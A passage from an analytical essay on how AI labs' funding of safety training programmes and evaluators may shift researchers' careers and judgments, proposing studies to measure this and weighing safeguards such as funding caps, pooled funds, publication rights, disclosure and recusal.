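The gap matters far more if a few people have most of the impact. Suppose a programme trains 1,000 people in the same eight-to-one proportion, and one of them starts a lab that does as much harm as 10,000 capabilities researchers. If all the safety researchers do good, the programme does about 5,700 units of net harm when *m* is 5, and 79,000 units of net good when *m* is 100. Kidd's figures describe typical researchers, so they are little help in estimating how often a programme produces a person who does that much harm.

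### Studies that could narrow the uncertainty

None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had said before a cohort began how it would measure success. One of the 17 was Anthropic's fellowship, and a comparison there would be especially useful for measuring a lab's influence.

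The auditor recommended comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, a method called regression discontinuity. Researchers have used it to study science grants and start-up accelerators. It works if the two groups are alike apart from the decision, which is plausible here because it is hard to predict who will do well. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The researcher had originally rated one of the two strongest performers below average. Kidd has also said that MATS rejects many very proficient applicants.

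Anthropic could apply this method to its fellowship. It would take everyone who scored close to the cut-off and check two years later where they worked, what they researched, and whether they had published anything critical of a lab. Career histories and papers are mostly public, though using application scores may require the applicants' consent. If the fellows had moved towards Anthropic's favourite topics and the applicants who narrowly missed out hadn't, the fellowship would probably be the cause.

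Choosing among good applicants by lottery would give clearer evidence. Kidd objected that MATS can't risk accepting weaker fellows when AGI may be only a few years away, and that its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. He also said the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. The near-miss comparison avoids the first two problems because it uses decisions that mentors have already made.

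But it measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. An organiser at another programme said they ran it mostly for the best three of about fifteen participants. The auditor replied that the best applicants would probably find safety jobs anyway, so a programme may change their careers least. This reply is less convincing when applied to lab influence, because a lab that changes what one future star works on may also change what the star's imitators work on.

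Small samples are a problem for both methods. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

*16/δ²* people in each group.

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 180 people in each group, which several programmes could reach by pooling their data. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 6,400 in each group, several times the number of people in the field. A small study that finds no difference would therefore be poor evidence that labs have no influence. One programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and plans to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

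Researchers' topics before and after joining a lab would be easier to study, because their papers are public. Suppose the share of a group's papers on topics that labs favour rises from 40 percent before the researchers join to 70 percent afterwards. If the share for similar researchers who stayed outside rose from 40 to 55 percent over the same period, joining a lab accounts for 15 of the 30 percentage points. This could underestimate labs' influence, because labs may also have caused part of the change outside. The nearest existing evidence is Holman and Bruner's comparison of one cardiologist's recommendations before and after he worked with drug companies.

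Blind ratings could show whether researchers admire an agenda because of who wrote it. MATS asks advisers to rate possible mentors and, Kidd explained, keeps the advisers' names secret so that they will be honest. But the advisers know whom they are rating, and Oliver Habryka complained that the published statistics gave him little to check. An experimenter could send the same research agenda to two groups of experts, with a lab's name on one version and a small non-profit's on the other. Any difference in the average rating would measure the effect of the lab's name. Lab staff and outsiders could then rate a version without a name, which could show whether they prefer different work. The hardest part would be finding agendas that experts wouldn't recognise.

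A fourth study would compare labs' own evaluations with independent ones. Epoch AI's test of o3 comes close, but it wasn't a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own. A fair comparison would use the same model and budget, and neither side would see the other's results before submitting its own. Chance alone would make the lab's result the more reassuring one in at least 15 of 20 tests only about 2 percent of the time. An evaluator that relies on the lab for access could run the same tests, to show whether its results were closer to the lab's or to a more independent group's.

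### Deciding with a wide range of estimates

The training programme has to answer the lab before anyone completes these studies. Suppose it values the grant's research at 2.5 units and believes that harm follows the threshold curve. Because people disagree about how to weight talent, it can't tell whether labs have 40 percent of the field or 80 percent. Moving eight people to labs could do anything from 0.26 to 4.0 units of harm, so the grant's net effect could range from 2.2 units of good to 1.5 units of harm.

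Now suppose a safeguard leaves the research intact but halves the number of people who move, from eight to four. The harm falls to between 0.14 and 2.0 units. The research is worth more than even the top of that range, so the programme can accept the grant without knowing how much influence labs already have.

Most safeguards cost something. Let *B* be the value of the research, *c* the cost of the safeguard, *φ* the fraction of the harm that remains, and *H* the highest plausible harm without the safeguard. The grant is worthwhile throughout the range if

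*B − c > φH*.

Here *φ* is one-half and *H* is 4.0, so the programme can afford to lose up to 0.5 units of research. If the safeguard costs 0.4, the possible results are:

| Decision | Net result if harm is lowest | Net result if harm is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Accept without a safeguard | +2.2 | −1.5 |
| Accept with a free safeguard | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Accept with a safeguard that costs 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

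If these two extremes are the only possibilities and there is no free safeguard, the costly safeguard gives the best average result whenever the chance of high harm is above 15 percent. So someone who puts that chance at 20 percent should make the same decision as someone who puts it at 90 percent.

A safeguard also makes it less important to know the exact harm. If the two extremes are equally likely, knowing in advance which is true would improve the average result by 0.75 units for a programme without a safeguard, but by only 0.14 units for one that could use the costly safeguard. So a cheap safeguard may be a better use of money than an expensive study, though a study could help many programmes at once.

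The range has to allow for what other programmes do. Suppose labs have 60 percent of the field, and two similar programmes follow a first in accepting the same grant. Together the three produce 7.5 units of research. If all three use a free safeguard, they do 6.0 units of harm. If only the first uses it, they do 9.9 units. A programme that relies on a safeguard should therefore tell the others about it.

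This approach can also make people too cautious, because someone can always imagine a worse case. If no affordable safeguard brings the highest plausible harm below the benefit, the programme has to estimate the odds, however roughly. Refusing every grant that could conceivably do harm would sacrifice a lot of useful research.

### What safeguards block and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it can block | Main cost |
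|---|---|---|
| Cap on funding from labs | Fear of losing a lab's money | Grants the organisation turns down |
| Pooled fund with independent selection | Labs choosing whose work grows | Administration, and less money from donors who want a say |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Labs hiding or softening findings | Access that labs no longer offer |
| Disclosure of money and ties | Readers mistaking a lab's ally for a neutral expert | Some time and privacy |
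| Recusal | People deciding matters in which they have a stake | Expertise |

There is little evidence on how well any of these work in AI safety, so medicine is a better guide.

A cap limits how much funding an organisation can lose by offending a lab. If a cap cuts the labs' share of an evaluator's budget from half to a fifth, the evaluator's reserves can replace that money for two and a half times as long. In the heart-drug case, losing his contracts would have cost Robert Winkle less under a cap, but the companies could still have helped his more optimistic colleagues grow.

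A pooled fund deals with that problem if labs have no say in who receives the money. But its managers must avoid rewarding success that lab money produced, which is the mistake the independent funder made in Holman and Bruner's model. A lottery among good proposals avoids this, though it will sometimes fund the weaker of two. Since experts had such trouble predicting how well junior researchers would do, the loss may be small.

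Oostrom's finding about unpublished trials gives the right to publish some of the strongest support from medicine. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish could prevent that kind of concealment, but the lab could still choose a gentler evaluator next time. The right is worth much more if the evaluator also has guaranteed access for several years.

Disclosure takes little effort, but it is a weak safeguard. It let the Cochrane reviewers measure how much more often sponsored studies favoured a product, but it didn't remove the difference. It also depends on people disclosing their ties thoroughly, and many of the social media papers with industry ties declared no competing interests.

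Recusal would have stopped Joel Morganroth from chairing the conference on how to evaluate the heart drugs, although he could still have presented his views. Recusal is harder to arrange in a small field. If 60 of the 100 people qualified to judge a grant have ties to labs, a randomly chosen panel of five has only a 1 percent chance of including no one with ties. A panel drawn from the other 40 might be biased against labs, since people who distrust labs are less likely to work with them. A reasonable compromise is to let people with ties answer the panel's questions but not vote.

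Disclosure and publication rights would do almost nothing to reduce the number of trainees who move to labs. The training programme needs a safeguard that affects trainees' careers, such as choosing trainees without the lab's involvement, finding more mentors at independent organisations, or having the lab agree not to recruit trainees for a year. One drawback is that some trainees might turn down a place on those terms.

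To filter applicants, MATS deliberately paid less than industry internships in 2023 and asked them to engage with difficult questions about AI safety, according to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. Kidd later defended low pay as a way to find people who care about more than money. But low pay also excludes people who can't afford to take it, and does little to deter someone who sees the programme as a route to a highly paid lab job.

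The programme can also set a limit in advance. At the highest harm in its range, each extra person who joins a lab does about 0.5 units of harm, so five extra people would cancel out the 2.5 units of research if the safeguard cost nothing. The programme expected that, without the grant, twelve of its twenty trainees would join labs. If more than seventeen join with the grant, it should refuse the next grant unless it has good evidence that its estimate of twelve was too low.
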